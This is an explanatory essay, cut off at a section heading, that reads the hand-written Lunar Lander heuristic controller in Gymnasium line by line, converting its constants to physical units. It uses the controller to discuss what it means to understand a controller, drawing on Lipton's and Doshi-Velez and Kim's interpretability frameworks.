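# Readable controllers, hand-written and learned: the Gymnasium Lunar Lander heuristic as a reference point

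## What a controller is and what the Lunar Lander task asks of one

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions. The Lunar Lander heuristic is a short hand-written controller that lands a simulated spacecraft on a flat pad between two flags. It comes with Lunar Lander, a standard practice task in Gymnasium, an open-source Python library that researchers use to train and compare controllers. The heuristic has about a dozen constants, and a person who reads the code can say what each one is for. Most other controllers for the task are neural networks, whose numbers come from training rather than being chosen one by one.

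The Lunar Lander task is small, and people solved it long ago, so a high score on it is no longer notable. It is still useful for studying readability because both readable and unreadable controllers perform it competently. This makes it possible to ask what a reader gains from the readable one, and how much of that gain remains when someone tunes it, rewrites it or replaces it with a trained network.

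### Controllers and feedback

The state is the set of measurements a controller receives, and the action is its response. The lander's state is eight numbers, including height and tilt, and each action fires one engine or none. Feedback means that each action affects the next measurements, which the controller uses to compute its next action. A car's cruise control works this way, as did the earliest feedback device on record, a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC.

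Many controllers start from an error, the difference between where the system should be and where it is. The simplest response is to push against the error in proportion to its size. The constant that multiplies the error is called a gain, and doubling it makes the controller push twice as hard for the same error.

Proportional control alone works badly on a spacecraft. Suppose the lander leans to one side and the controller fires a side engine to bring it upright. The engine changes how fast the lander turns, and the turning continues after the engine stops, because there is no air to slow it. The lander arrives upright while still rotating, swings past and leans the other way. Proportional-derivative control, or PD control, cures this with a second term that opposes the rate of change:

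push = Kp × (target angle − angle) − Kd × turning speed

If the two gains are Kp = 1 and Kd = 2, the target angle is zero, and the lander is leaning by 0.2 radians but already turning back at 0.1 radians a second, then the proportional term is −0.2 and the derivative term is +0.2. They cancel, so the controller stops pushing before the lander is upright, and a moment later it begins to brake. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, combining derivative control with proportional control helps to stabilise systems whose output accumulates their input. The lander does this twice, since thrust builds up into speed and speed into position. Industrial controllers often add a third, integral term to correct persistent errors.

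### Learned policies

Reinforcement learning produces a controller, which researchers in the field call a policy, by trial and error. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced Gymnasium's predecessor, describes an agent that takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward of an episode is its return. Textbook notation, as in slides from McGill University (2022), usually discounts later rewards so that they count for less, but the lander's score is a plain sum.

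A neural network policy takes the eight numbers of the state, forms weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function and repeats the process through a few layers. The last layer outputs, for example, one score for each available action. Training adjusts the weights over many episodes, and in one common family of methods it makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. A modest network for the lander, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, has 4,996 learned weights and offsets. Anyone can print these numbers, but none has a documented purpose, because no one chose its value with a purpose in mind.

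### What the lander senses and does

The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the task's official documentation, lists eight state variables in this order: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and two numbers that record whether each leg is touching the ground. The pad is always at (0, 0), so the position variables give the lander's exact location relative to its goal, which removes one of the usual difficulties of real robotics. The state variables do not describe the terrain.

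The standard task has four actions: do nothing, fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right orientation engine. Each engine is either off or at full throttle, which the documentation justifies by Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control that implies this is the best way to fly such a rocket. The controller can fire only one engine at a time, so when the lander needs both to slow its fall and to correct its tilt, the controller has to choose between them.

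A continuous version removes that conflict. Its action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side engines. The main engine is off below zero, and its throttle rises from 50% to 100% as its number goes from zero to one. The side engines are off between −0.5 and 0.5 and run at half power or more outside that range. Neither version allows an engine to fire at less than half power.

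The simulation runs at 50 steps a second, and the controller chooses a new action at every step. A lander that began at rest and never fired an engine would hit the ground in about 1.4 seconds, or about 70 steps. Based on the values in the source code, the main engine's thrust is about 1.7 times the lander's weight, which is enough to stop a fall if the controller starts braking in time.

### How the environment scores a landing

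The exact reward is in the source code, Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, named here for Oleg Klimov, who created the environment. The copy described is the one for version 2 of the task, and the later version history lists no change to the reward. At each step the program computes a quantity called shaping, which rates the lander's present situation:

shaping = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × |angle| + 10 × number of legs on the ground

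The reward for each step is the change in shaping since the previous step, minus a fuel penalty. The penalty is 0.3 points for each step of full main-engine thrust and 0.03 for each step of a side engine. Moving towards the pad, slowing down and straightening up all earn points immediately, and undoing any of them loses those points. Each leg that touches the ground earns ten points, which are lost if the lander bounces off again.

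The last step of an episode scores −100 if the lander's body touches the ground or the lander drifts off either side of the screen, and +100 if the lander comes to rest. The header of the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* also lists a limit of 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of flight. A lander still hovering at the limit gets neither the bonus nor the penalty. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call this truncation, as opposed to termination, and explain why a learning algorithm must tell them apart. No more reward can follow a termination, but a truncated episode could have continued, so the algorithm should still estimate what its final state was worth.

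Each step's reward includes the change in shaping, so the sum of these changes over an episode depends only on the lander's starting and final states. A typical return can therefore be worked out by hand. The lander starts about 1.41 units above the pad, in the scaled units of the state, so its initial shaping is about −141, ignoring speed. At rest on the pad with both legs down, its shaping is about +20. The descent therefore adds about 161 points, and landing safely adds another 100. According to a comment in the code, the heuristic loses about 30 points to fuel use, equivalent to 100 steps, or two seconds, of main-engine thrust. The total is roughly 230, plus the points the lander gains by losing its initial speed. By the same arithmetic, a lander that falls with its engines off gets a return somewhere near −140.

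According to the documentation, an episode counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points. A good landing can waste some fuel or touch down a little off centre and still reach that score, but there is very little room for anything worse. The code doesn't check whether the lander is on the pad, so it gives the 100 points for coming to rest on any patch of ground. Missing the pad lowers the score only through the distance term, by about 50 points for a landing halfway between the pad and the edge of the screen. Quite different flights can therefore have the same return. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant for research on several objectives at once, reports the outcome, shaping, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel as four separate numbers.

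### What varies from one episode to the next

Each episode begins with the lander upright at the top centre of the screen. The program then applies a random force, with separately drawn horizontal and vertical components, so the lander may start out drifting left or right and rising or falling. According to a comment in the code, raising the constant that sets the size of this force makes the game harder. The program also generates the ground at random, drawing heights for a row of points and smoothing them into hills. It keeps the middle points level, so the pad is always flat and spans the central fifth of the screen's width.

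The engines also add noise. The strength of each main-engine burst varies randomly by up to half, and its direction varies slightly. A controller that replayed a fixed list of actions would drift from its intended path, which is one practical reason the task needs feedback.

Wind is optional and off by default. A user who turns it on gets a sideways force and a separate twisting force, each following the formula

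tanh(sin(2k(t + C)) + sin(πk(t + C)))

where k is 0.01, t counts steps and C is a random starting point. The two sine waves take about six seconds and four seconds to complete a cycle, so the wind shifts slowly compared with the controller's decisions, and the combined pattern never exactly repeats. Both forces stop as soon as a leg touches the ground. The user can also set the maximum strength of each force and change the gravity.

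### From Gym to Gymnasium

Klimov wrote the environment in the early days of OpenAI Gym, a toolkit released in 2016, and modelled it on the Atari game of the same name. Brockman and colleagues say that tasks built on Box2D, the open-source physics engine behind the lander, were added after Gym's first beta release. They also committed to raising the version number in an environment's name whenever the environment changed, because results from before and after a change are not comparable.

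Version 0 was the original. Version 1 added the two leg contacts to the state and a ten-point reward for them, rescaled the reward around 200 points, and made the starting push harder. Version 2 added a penalty for using fuel and later gained wind options without a change in version number.

OpenAI put few resources into Gym after its release. According to the Farama Foundation (2022), a nonprofit that maintains reinforcement learning software, nobody was maintaining the library by late 2020, and OpenAI handed control of it to outside developers in early 2021. In October 2022 those developers announced the foundation and moved their work to a successor library, Gymnasium. Gymnasium 1.0.0, released in October 2024, introduced version 3 of the lander. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* attribute the new version to two fixes. The program had not always cleared the old simulated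 world between episodes, which could make supposedly identical runs differ, and it had not drawn a new wind pattern for each episode. The documentation also records wider declared ranges for the state variables. The lander was still at version 3 in Gymnasium 1.3.0, released in April 2026. A published score means little without its version number, though for flights in still air the change from version 2 to version 3 matters much less than the earlier ones.

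### Why a controller came with the task

Gym's designers deliberately supplied environments and left the agents to users. Brockman and colleagues write that the toolkit has no agent class and does not prescribe what an agent should look like. The heuristic is an exception, though it is an ordinary function near the bottom of the lander's source file and not part of the library's interface. Its docstring, the function's introductory comment, lists two uses, "Testing" and "Demonstration rollout". A rollout is one episode played from start to finish. If a user runs the file directly, the heuristic lands the craft on screen while the program prints the state and the running score every 20 steps.

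Both uses call for a controller that works without any training. A person who has just installed the library can watch a landing immediately, and a developer who has changed the physics can check that a landing is still possible. The fuel comment gives the fuel penalty for a normal landing under the penalty rates in the code, which suggests that the heuristic also served as a benchmark.

There are many learned controllers for the task. Towers and colleagues describe the Box2D tasks as a "very tractable challenge" for learning algorithms, and list several free libraries with ready-to-run versions of the standard algorithms. The OpenAI Gym wiki's user-edited *Leaderboard* requires an average return of 200 over 100 consecutive episodes, a stricter test than the documentation's. It has 22 entries for the four-action lander and 14 for the continuous one. The four-action entries needed from 16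 to 499,474 episodes before solving the task. For two other tasks, Mountain Car and Bipedal Walker, the page also includes hand-written formulas, which need no learning episodes. No one entered such a formula for the lander, although its source file already contained one.

Swapping a hand-written controller for a learned one, or the reverse, takes almost no work. The example program on the Farama Foundation's front page for Gymnasium flies the lander with random actions, and a comment marks the single line where a user inserts a policy. Either the heuristic or a trained network can go there, because both take the same eight numbers and return one of the same four actions.

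## Reading the heuristic line by line

The heuristic takes up fewer than thirty lines of working code near the end of *lunar_lander.py*. It takes the environment and the state as inputs and returns one action. It stores nothing between calls, so the same state always produces the same action. The function computes a target angle and a target height, compares them with the lander's current state to get two corrections, and uses these to choose an engine.

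The code refers to each state variable by its position in the list. The entries s[0] and s[1] are the horizontal and vertical position, s[2] and s[3] are the matching velocities, s[4] is the angle, s[5] is the angular velocity, and s[6] and s[7] are the leg contacts. A lander to the right of the pad has a positive s[0], and a falling lander has a negative s[3]. The sign of the angle is less obvious, and the file doesn't explain it. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025) point out in *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* that the angle is positive when the lander leans left. They described the heuristic's strategy in plain English so that a language model could build a similar controller.

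### The target angle and the target height

The first line sets the angle at which the lander should fly:

`angle_targ = s[0] * 0.5 + s[2] * 1.0`

The author's comment is "angle should point towards center". The lander moves sideways mainly by leaning and firing its main engine, because the side engines are weak. When the lander is to the right of the pad, s[0] is positive, so the target is a lean to the left, and the main engine pushes the lander back towards the middle. The second term adds more left lean if the lander is moving right. A lander returning quickly to the pad therefore starts to brake before it arrives by leaning the other way.

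This line is a PD controller that outputs an angle rather than an engine command. A later line uses that angle as the target of a second PD controller. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, and it is common in flying robots. Bitcraze, which makes the Crazyflie drone, describes four levels in the drone's firmware, each feeding its output to the next: position, velocity, attitude and attitude rate. The heuristic has two levels for sideways motion and one for height.

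The next four lines keep the target angle between −0.4 and 0.4. The comment reads "more than 0.4 radians (22 degrees) is bad", though 0.4 radians is closer to 23 degrees. The author doesn't explain why. A lander leaning further may need too long to straighten up before touchdown. This is a likelier reason than lost upward thrust, since a lean of 0.4 radians loses only about 8% of it, and the main engine could carry the lander's weight at a lean of more than 50 degrees.

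The target height comes next:

`hover_targ = 0.55 * np.abs(s[0])`

Here np.abs takes the absolute value, so only the distance from the centre matters. According to the comment, "target y should be proportional to horizontal offset". The target heights therefore form a V with its point on the pad. A lander far to one side should stay high and come down only as it approaches the middle. The state contains nothing about the terrain, so this slope is also the heuristic's only protection against hills.

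### The two corrections

Two lines turn the targets into corrections:

angle_todo = 0.5 × (target angle − angle) − 1.0 × angular velocity

hover_todo = 0.5 × (target height − height) − 0.5 × vertical velocity

Both angle_todo and hover_todo have the PD form. The lander should turn left when angle_todo is positive and right when it is negative. It needs upward thrust when hover_todo is positive. A negative hover_todo leads to no action, because the lander has no engine that pushes down and gravity pulls it down anyway.

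*GIBBON* (2021), a paper on automatic optimisation that uses the lander as a test problem, calls the heuristic a "hard-coded PID controller". However, the heuristic has no integral term, the I in PID. This matters when a steady force such as wind acts on the system.

If either leg is touching the ground, the function overrides both corrections, setting angle_todo to zero and hover_todo to −0.5 × s[3], which depends only on the vertical speed. The code comment reads "override to reduce fall speed, that's all we need after contact". With angle_todo at zero, the side engines stop firing as soon as one leg touches down. If the lander arrives tilted, the ground and the legs have to level it.

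### Choosing one engine

In the standard four-action version, the last part of the function applies these rules in order:

1. If hover_todo is greater than 0.05 and also greater than the size of angle_todo, fire the main engine.
2. Otherwise, if angle_todo is below −0.05, fire the right orientation engine.
3. Otherwise, if angle_todo is above 0.05, fire the left orientation engine.
4. Otherwise, do nothing.

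The left engine pushes the top of the lander to the left, and the right engine pushes it to the right. The controller does not correct errors between −0.05 and 0.05, a range called a deadband. Without it, an engine would fire at almost every step to correct errors too small to matter.

A conflict between the two corrections never leaves all the engines off. If hover_todo is above 0.05 but no greater than the absolute value of angle_todo, then that absolute value is also above 0.05, so a side engine fires.

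*InterPReT* (2026), a paper on training controllers with help from non-specialists, includes six instructions for the lander in its prompts, and each corresponds to part of the heuristic. They are to point towards the centre (the target angle), to avoid tilting too much (the limit on that angle), to use the main engine when too low and too far from the pad (the target height), to use it when falling too fast (the vertical speed term), to use only the main engine after contact (the override), and to leave the engines off when they aren't needed (the deadband). The instructions don't include the heuristic's numbers, which are harder to interpret.

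### Converting to physical units

The state variables do not have consistent units. The Farama Foundation lists this among the environment's "unexpected bugs" and gives a conversion factor for each variable. The screen is 20 units wide in the simulator's own unit of length. The conversion multiplies horizontal position by 10, height by 6.667, horizontal velocity by 5, vertical velocity by 7.5 and angular velocity by 2.5. The angle is already in radians.

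The inconsistency arises in the source code, which divides each position by half the width or half the height of the screen but multiplies each velocity by that same half-width or half-height, where a consistent scaling would divide. The code then divides the velocities by the 50 steps in a second. As a result, s[2] is the change in s[0] over two seconds at the present speed, while s[3] is the change in s[1] over about 0.89 seconds. The documentation also wrongly describes the angular velocity as "in units of 0.4 radians per second". One unit of s[5] is 2.5 radians per second, which matches the conversion factor the documentation gives.

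With x and y for position, vx and vy for velocity, θ for the angle and ω for angular velocity, all in physical units, s[0] is x/10 and s[2] is vx/5. The target angle is then

0.5 × x/10 + 1.0 × vx/5 = 0.05x + 0.2vx radians

The other lines convert in the same way.

| Quantity | In the code | In physical units |
|---|---|---|
| Target angle | 0.5 s[0] + 1.0 s[2] | 0.05x + 0.2vx |
| Target height | 0.55 × size of s[0] | 0.367 × size of x |
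| angle_todo | 0.5 (target − s[4]) − 1.0 s[5] | 0.5 (target − θ) − 0.4ω |
| hover_todo | 0.5 (target − s[1]) − 0.5 s[3] | 0.075 (target − y) − 0.067vy |

In physical units, the target angle equals 0.05 × (x + 4vx), where x + 4vx is the lander's horizontal position in four seconds if its velocity stays the same. The heuristic therefore sets the lean by the lander's predicted position rather than its present one. The turning correction likewise uses a prediction 0.8 seconds ahead, and the height correction uses one 0.89 seconds ahead. Reading the raw constants as if they were in physical units would give 2, 2 and 1 seconds instead.

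The conversion also lets a reader check whether the gains are sensible. According to Sturm's lecture course *Autonomous Navigation for Flying Robots*, at the Technical University of Munich, gains that are too large cause overshooting and oscillation, and gains that are too small make the system slow to settle. Suppose the main engine carries the lander's weight on average and the lander reaches its target angle quickly. Gravity is 10 units per second squared, so for small angles the sideways acceleration is about −10 times the target angle, or −0.5x − 2vx. A system with this equation returns to the centre without overshooting, but its slower part takes about 3.4 seconds to shrink to a third, which is a long time compared with a landing. The heuristic's sideways control is therefore on the cautious side.

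In roughly half of all episodes, the target angle is already at its limit of 0.4 at the first step. The random push at the start of an episode can give the lander a sideways speed of up to about 4 units a second in either direction, and a speed of 2 is enough to bring the target angle to the limit.

### The hidden landing speed

No line in the function mentions a landing speed, but three of its constants combine to set one. The main engine can fire only when hover_todo is above 0.05. Directly above the pad the target height is zero, so the condition is

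−0.5 s[1] − 0.5 s[3] > 0.05

Dividing by 0.5 and rearranging gives s[3] < −s[1] − 0.1, and in physical units this becomes

vy < −(1.125y + 0.75)

This is a speed limit for the descent, and it tightens as the lander gets lower. At the starting height of about 9.4 units, the lander may fall at up to 11.3 units a second before the main engine fires. At 4 units the limit is 5.25, and at the pad it is 0.75. After a leg touches the ground, the override leaves the limit at 0.75. Away from the centre, the formula uses the height above the V-shaped target line in place of y, so the limit is stricter there.

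This is hard to see from the raw constants. The 0.75 comes from the deadband, which looks like a way to save fuel and appears in a different part of the function from the vertical speed term. The 1.125 is the ratio of two scale factors, 7.5 and 6.667, and appears nowhere in the code. It comes through unchanged because the height and speed gains happen to be equal. If a developer changed the screen height or the number of steps per second, the heuristic would fly differently even though its constants were the same.

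The deadband allows the lander to land. Without it, the limit would be 1.125y, which falls to zero at the pad, and the lander would approach the ground more and more slowly without quite reaching it. Someone who thought the 0.05 was only a noise filter might reduce it to make the controller more precise, which would make landings much slower.

Because of the deadband, a motionless lander gets upward thrust only once it is 0.67 units below its target height, and this thrust holds it in the air if it is far enough from the centre. The holding height drops to pad level about 1.8 units from the centre, and the pad extends 2 units each way, so the heuristic lowers the lander to pad level only when it is over the pad. The path there may not be clear, because four units from the centre the holding height is about 0.8 units above the pad, while the terrain code can generate hills there that rise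 about 1.1 units above it.

The formula also predicts a complete flight. A lander that starts at rest above the pad falls freely for about 0.8 seconds and reaches the limit at a height of 6.3 units. There the limit tightens faster than the engine can slow the lander, so the engine must stay on until the lander is back within the limit, a little above 4 units. The engine then switches on and off to follow the limit down. The descent takes a little under three seconds, or about 140 steps. Zhu and colleagues give around 200 steps for a typical successful landing, which is reasonable for flights that also have to cancel a sideways push and settle on the ground.

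It is useful to compare this with a descent limit whose author gave his reasons. Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, trains a neural network for the same lander by scoring each action on whether it moves the lander's velocities towards recommended values. The recommended descent speed at height h is at most

√(0.8² + 2ah)

where a is a planned deceleration. This is the speed from which a lander slowing steadily at rate a would reach the ground at 0.8 metres a second, with the simulator's unit taken as a metre. Yang chose 0.8 because it is below the highest speed that the lander survives. A second condition slows the descent further if the lander would otherwise reach the ground before it was above the pad, which is the job of the V-shaped target in the heuristic. In still air the trained networks first touched the ground at a median of 0.65 metres a second.

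The two touchdown speeds, 0.75 and 0.8, are close, but a reader can check only Yang's reasoning, because the heuristic's author gave no argument for the value 0.05. Yang assumes that the main engine fires in half of the steps and sets a to half of the resulting deceleration, which gives (engine acceleration/2 − gravity)/2. In the source code, the engine's acceleration is about 1.7 times gravity, so an engine that fires half the time cannot hold the lander up, and the formula gives a negative number. Either the printed formula contains a mistake or Yang used a different value for the thrust.

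### One state worked by hand

Take the state (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, −0.8, 0.05, 0, 0, 0). The lander is 2 units to the right of the centre and 3.3 units up. It is drifting right at 0.5 units a second, falling at 6 units a second and leaning very slightly to the left. The calculation has four steps:

- target angle = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.4
- target height = 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11
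- angle_todo = (0.2 − 0.05) × 0.5 − 0 = 0.075
- hover_todo = (0.11 − 0.5) × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.195 + 0.4 = 0.205

Both corrections are above 0.05, so both engines have work to do. The height correction is larger, and the main engine fires.

If the vertical velocity is −0.4, which is 3 units a second, and everything else stays the same, the height correction drops to −0.195 + 0.2 = 0.005, inside the deadband. The turning correction is still 0.075, so the left engine fires and turns the lander towards its target lean. Checking the speed limit gives the same answer more quickly. The limit at this position is about 3.7 units a second, which the lander exceeds in the first case, falling at 6, but not in the second, falling at 3.

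A vertical velocity of −0.5, or 3.75 units a second downward, is just over the limit. The height correction is 0.055, which would otherwise be enough to fire the main engine, but the angle correction is larger, at 0.075, so the left engine fires instead. In this position the main engine fires only if the lander is falling at more than 4.05 units a second.

The code compares the two corrections as plain numbers, although one comes from heights and speeds and the other from angles, so the gains determine how much a speed error counts relative to an angle error. In physical units, an extra 1 unit a second of falling speed has the same weight as 0.13 radians (about 8 degrees) of angle error, or as a turning speed of 0.17 radians a second. Yang made a similar judgement explicitly when scoring actions, treating 1 metre a second of vertical speed error as equally serious as 0.3 radians a second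 of turning speed error. Whoever wrote the heuristic made the judgement implicitly, through the gains, and may not have thought of it as a choice.

### The continuous version

If the environment uses continuous actions, the function computes the same targets, corrections and override but replaces the final rules with two formulas:

main engine command = 20 × hover_todo − 1

side engine command = −20 × angle_todo

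The continuous version then limits both commands to the range from −1 to 1. The main engine starts at half power when its command passes zero, which happens at a hover_todo of 0.05, as in the four-action version. It reaches full power at 0.1. The side engines start when their command passes 0.5 in either direction, which happens at an angle_todo of 0.025. They reach full power at 0.05, the threshold at which the four-action version starts them. If the lander is not turning, the continuous version starts to correct an angle error at 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, while the four-action version waits until the error is twice as large.

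The minus sign in the second formula is there only to match the numbering of the engines. A negative command fires the left engine, which a positive angle_todo also selects in the four-action version.

The bigger difference is that the continuous version can fire both engines together. In the worked state, the main and side commands are 3.1 and −1.5, which are limited to 1 and −1, so the main engine and the left engine both run at full power. With the slower fall, the main command is −0.9, and only the left engine runs. The continuous version therefore doesn't need to compare the two corrections, so it has no implicit exchange rate between falling speed and angle.

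The four-action version compares the turning and height corrections to decide which engine to fire first, which also safeguards against firing the main engine at a bad angle. The continuous version has no such comparison. Suppose a lander is in the air, tilted 90 degrees and falling too fast. The turning correction is then about 0.79, more than the height correction would be in any ordinary descent, so the four-action version turns the lander upright before it fires the main engine. The continuous version fires the main engine at once, and the thrust goes sideways. Nothing in the file shows whether the safeguard was intentional.

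By the same arithmetic as before, the continuous version should also touch down a little faster, at about 0.95 units a second compared with about 0.75 for the four-action version. Its main engine starts at half power, which produces less thrust than the lander's weight, so at first it only slows the acceleration of the fall. The lander has to exceed the limit by some margin before the thrust matches its weight.

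### What the source file leaves out

A reader can work out what every constant does, but not where any of them came from. The file gives no derivation, units or record of tests. Most of the values are round numbers such as 0.5, 1.0 and 0.05, which suggests that the author adjusted them by hand while watching the lander fly. Sturm notes that engineers often tune gains manually. In *Discretization and PID control*, an exercise for students at the Technical University of Denmark, Herlau (2024) tells them to find the gains for a balancing pendulum by guessing and using their intuition, and adds "that was what I did". The same exercise includes a different hand-written lander controller. Herlau replaced its original parameters with his own and reports that his version works about 95% of the time. Evidently, more than one set of numbers can solve the task.

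The 0.55 in the target height is the only constant that looks adjusted. With 0.5, the heuristic would lower the lander to pad level exactly at the edge of the pad, 2 units from the centre. With 0.55, it does so slightly inside the edge. The author may have added this margin on purpose, or may have seen a few landings miss and raised the number until the misses stopped; the code fits both explanations equally well.

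The author did not record which alternatives he tried or what he was trying to improve, so the heuristic might be the first version that landed or the best of many. Zhu and colleagues observe that it does not specifically optimise for reward, and none of its lines uses the reward formula. The number of adjustable constants depends on how they are counted. The four-action version has eleven if each pair of matching positive and negative limits counts once. Among papers that searched over the constants automatically, *GIBBON* counts seven and *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) counts twelve.

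The most practical omission is the range of states the author meant the heuristic to handle. Its docstring describes the eight inputs but gives no limits for them. Ordinary starting states are clearly included, though Zhu and colleagues found that about one landing in ten fails even from those. Stronger gravity and wind are more doubtful, because the heuristic's constants stay the same when a user changes either. The heuristic also has no integral term, so it handles steady wind badly. At the default maximum strength, a constant wind would accelerate the lander sideways at about 3 units per second squared. To stop drifting, the lander would have to lean into the wind by nearly 0.3 radians, and the target-angle formula produces that much lean only when the lander is almost 6 units from the centre, well outside the flags. The simulated wind changes direction every few seconds, so the actual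 error would vary and isn't practical to work out by hand.

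## Stating what it means to understand a controller, and measuring it

A reader of the heuristic can work out which engine will fire in any state, but not why the author set the deadband at 0.05. These are two kinds of understanding, and a controller can allow one without the other. A claim that people understand a controller is hard to check unless it specifies something they can do.

### Five abilities

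The table separates five things a designer may be able to do. For each, it gives an example question about the heuristic and how far one can answer it from the code alone.

| Ability | Example question | Does the code answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the output by hand | Which engine fires in this state? | Yes, exactly |
| Say what each part is for | Why does the target height rise away from the pad? | Yes, for most parts |
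| Predict the effect of an edit | What changes if the deadband doubles? | Yes for the actions, partly for the flight |
| Say where the controller will fail | Which starting pushes end in a crash? | It only suggests guesses to test |
| Trace each choice to an intention | Why 0.05 and not 0.03? | Almost never |

The four-action version of the heuristic computes its output with 14 arithmetic operations, counting absolute values, and at most eight comparisons. A person with a pencil can do this in a few minutes. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units needs 4,864 multiplications for one action, which would take a person more than 13 hours at ten seconds each.

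A reader can state the purpose of most lines of the heuristic, but a single constant may have no meaning of its own. In the four-action version, a developer could multiply seven of the eleven constants by the same positive number without changing any action. The seven are the four gains in the two corrections, the gain used after contact and the two deadband limits. Only their ratios matter, so explaining what one of the 0.5s among them is for requires mentioning the others.

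Some edits have effects that a reader can calculate in advance. If the main engine's deadband limit goes from 0.05 to 0.1, the descent limit at the pad doubles, from 0.75 to 1.5 units a second. If the gain on sideways speed goes from 1.0 to 0.5, the simplified equation for sideways motion becomes

sideways acceleration = −0.5x − vx

A system with this equation settles faster than the original but overshoots the centre by about 4%. The real overshoot would be larger because the lander takes time to turn. Both predictions are specific enough that a simulation could disprove them.

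The code helps much less with failures. Zhu and colleagues found by measurement that about one landing in ten fails, and no line of the function shows which ones will. A reader can list possible causes, such as a hill in the path of a lander approaching from the side, but whether a given flight crashes also depends on the simulator. A touchdown at 1.5 units a second is safe if the legs keep the body off the ground. That depends on joint limits elsewhere in *lunar_lander.py*, whose values the author describes in a comment as "The most esoteric numbers here".

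Intentions are the hardest to recover, because the file almost never gives a reason for a value. The author may remember his reasons and so be able to explain values that no other reader of the code can. How well someone understands a controller therefore depends on the person and the surrounding records as well as on the program.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Machine learning researchers use the word interpretability for several of these abilities at once. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that it covers several distinct ideas. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's decisions without necessarily showing how it makes them. He then divides transparency into three properties:

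- Simulatability concerns the whole model. In the strictest sense, a person can contemplate the entire model at once, and can take an input and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. For deep networks, according to Lipton, nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem.

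Lipton's "simulatability" matches computing the output by hand, and his "decomposability" matches saying what each part is for. He has no separate term for predicting the effects of edits, locating failures or recovering intentions.

He also warns against trusting decomposability too quickly. It requires inputs that are individually meaningful, and a linear model's weights can change with which inputs are chosen and how they are prepared. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The lander's inconsistent units cause a milder form of this problem, because a reader who takes the heuristic's constants at face value gets the wrong prediction times.

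The heuristic has no learning algorithm, so algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense hardly applies to it. The nearest equivalent is how the author chose the constants, which was not recorded. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton for the same three terms but defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematical process from input to output. The heuristic easily meets that definition, and so does any network whose weights are public. This illustrates Lipton's advice that every claim about interpretability should fix a definition first.

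Lipton's best-known argument is that no model is interpretable merely because of its type. A deep decision tree, a long list of rules or a linear model with very many inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, with each answer leading to another question or an output. A tree with ten levels can contain 1,023 questions, but computing one action takes only ten of them. A lander network with two hidden layers of four units has 76 weights and offsets, but computing an action takes 64 multiplications. The network is easier to read in full, although the tree is easier to run by hand. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for one output.

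Lipton writes mainly about models that make separate predictions, but a controller's output changes its next input. A person who can simulate the heuristic in Lipton's sense, by computing one action, may therefore still be unable to predict where the lander will come down. Calculating every action in a descent of 140 steps takes nearly 2,000 arithmetic operations, not counting the simulator's physics.

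Post-hoc explanations have a different weakness in that they can be plausible but wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game while a second model, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. Nothing guaranteed that those words matched how the first model chose its actions. Comments in hand-written code carry a similar risk, because the computer ignores them. If a developer raised the heuristic's angle limit to 0.6 but left the comment that more than 0.4 is bad, the program would still run.

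### Evaluation with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They argue that a system doesn't need to be interpretable if its errors have no serious consequences or if long use has shown that it works. Interpretability is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, so that a good score doesn't guarantee a good result.

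"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty. Random variation in the lander's main engine is a source of uncertainty, and a designer can measure its effect by running many episodes. The scoring shows incompleteness, because the lander earns 100 points for coming to rest on any patch of ground, although the task is to land on the pad. Running more episodes would give a more precise average of the same imperfect score, but a reader can see from the heuristic's first line that it steers for the pad.

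Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three kinds of evaluation. The most direct and most expensive is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For a controller, engineers might look for faults with and without an explanation, and the experimenter would count the faults they found. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much explanations written by people help.

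Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that non-experts can take part. In forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and say what would need to change to get a different one. In the state worked through earlier, the lander is falling at 6 units a second and the heuristic fires the main engine. One correct counterfactual answer is that the heuristic would fire the left engine instead if the lander were falling slower than about 4.05 units a second. A third option is to show participants two explanations and ask which is better.

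Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal quantity, such as the depth of a decision tree, that is assumed to track how well people would understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the approach most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model or the quantity. They add that it may also suit immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

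### Running time and size as stand-ins for a reader

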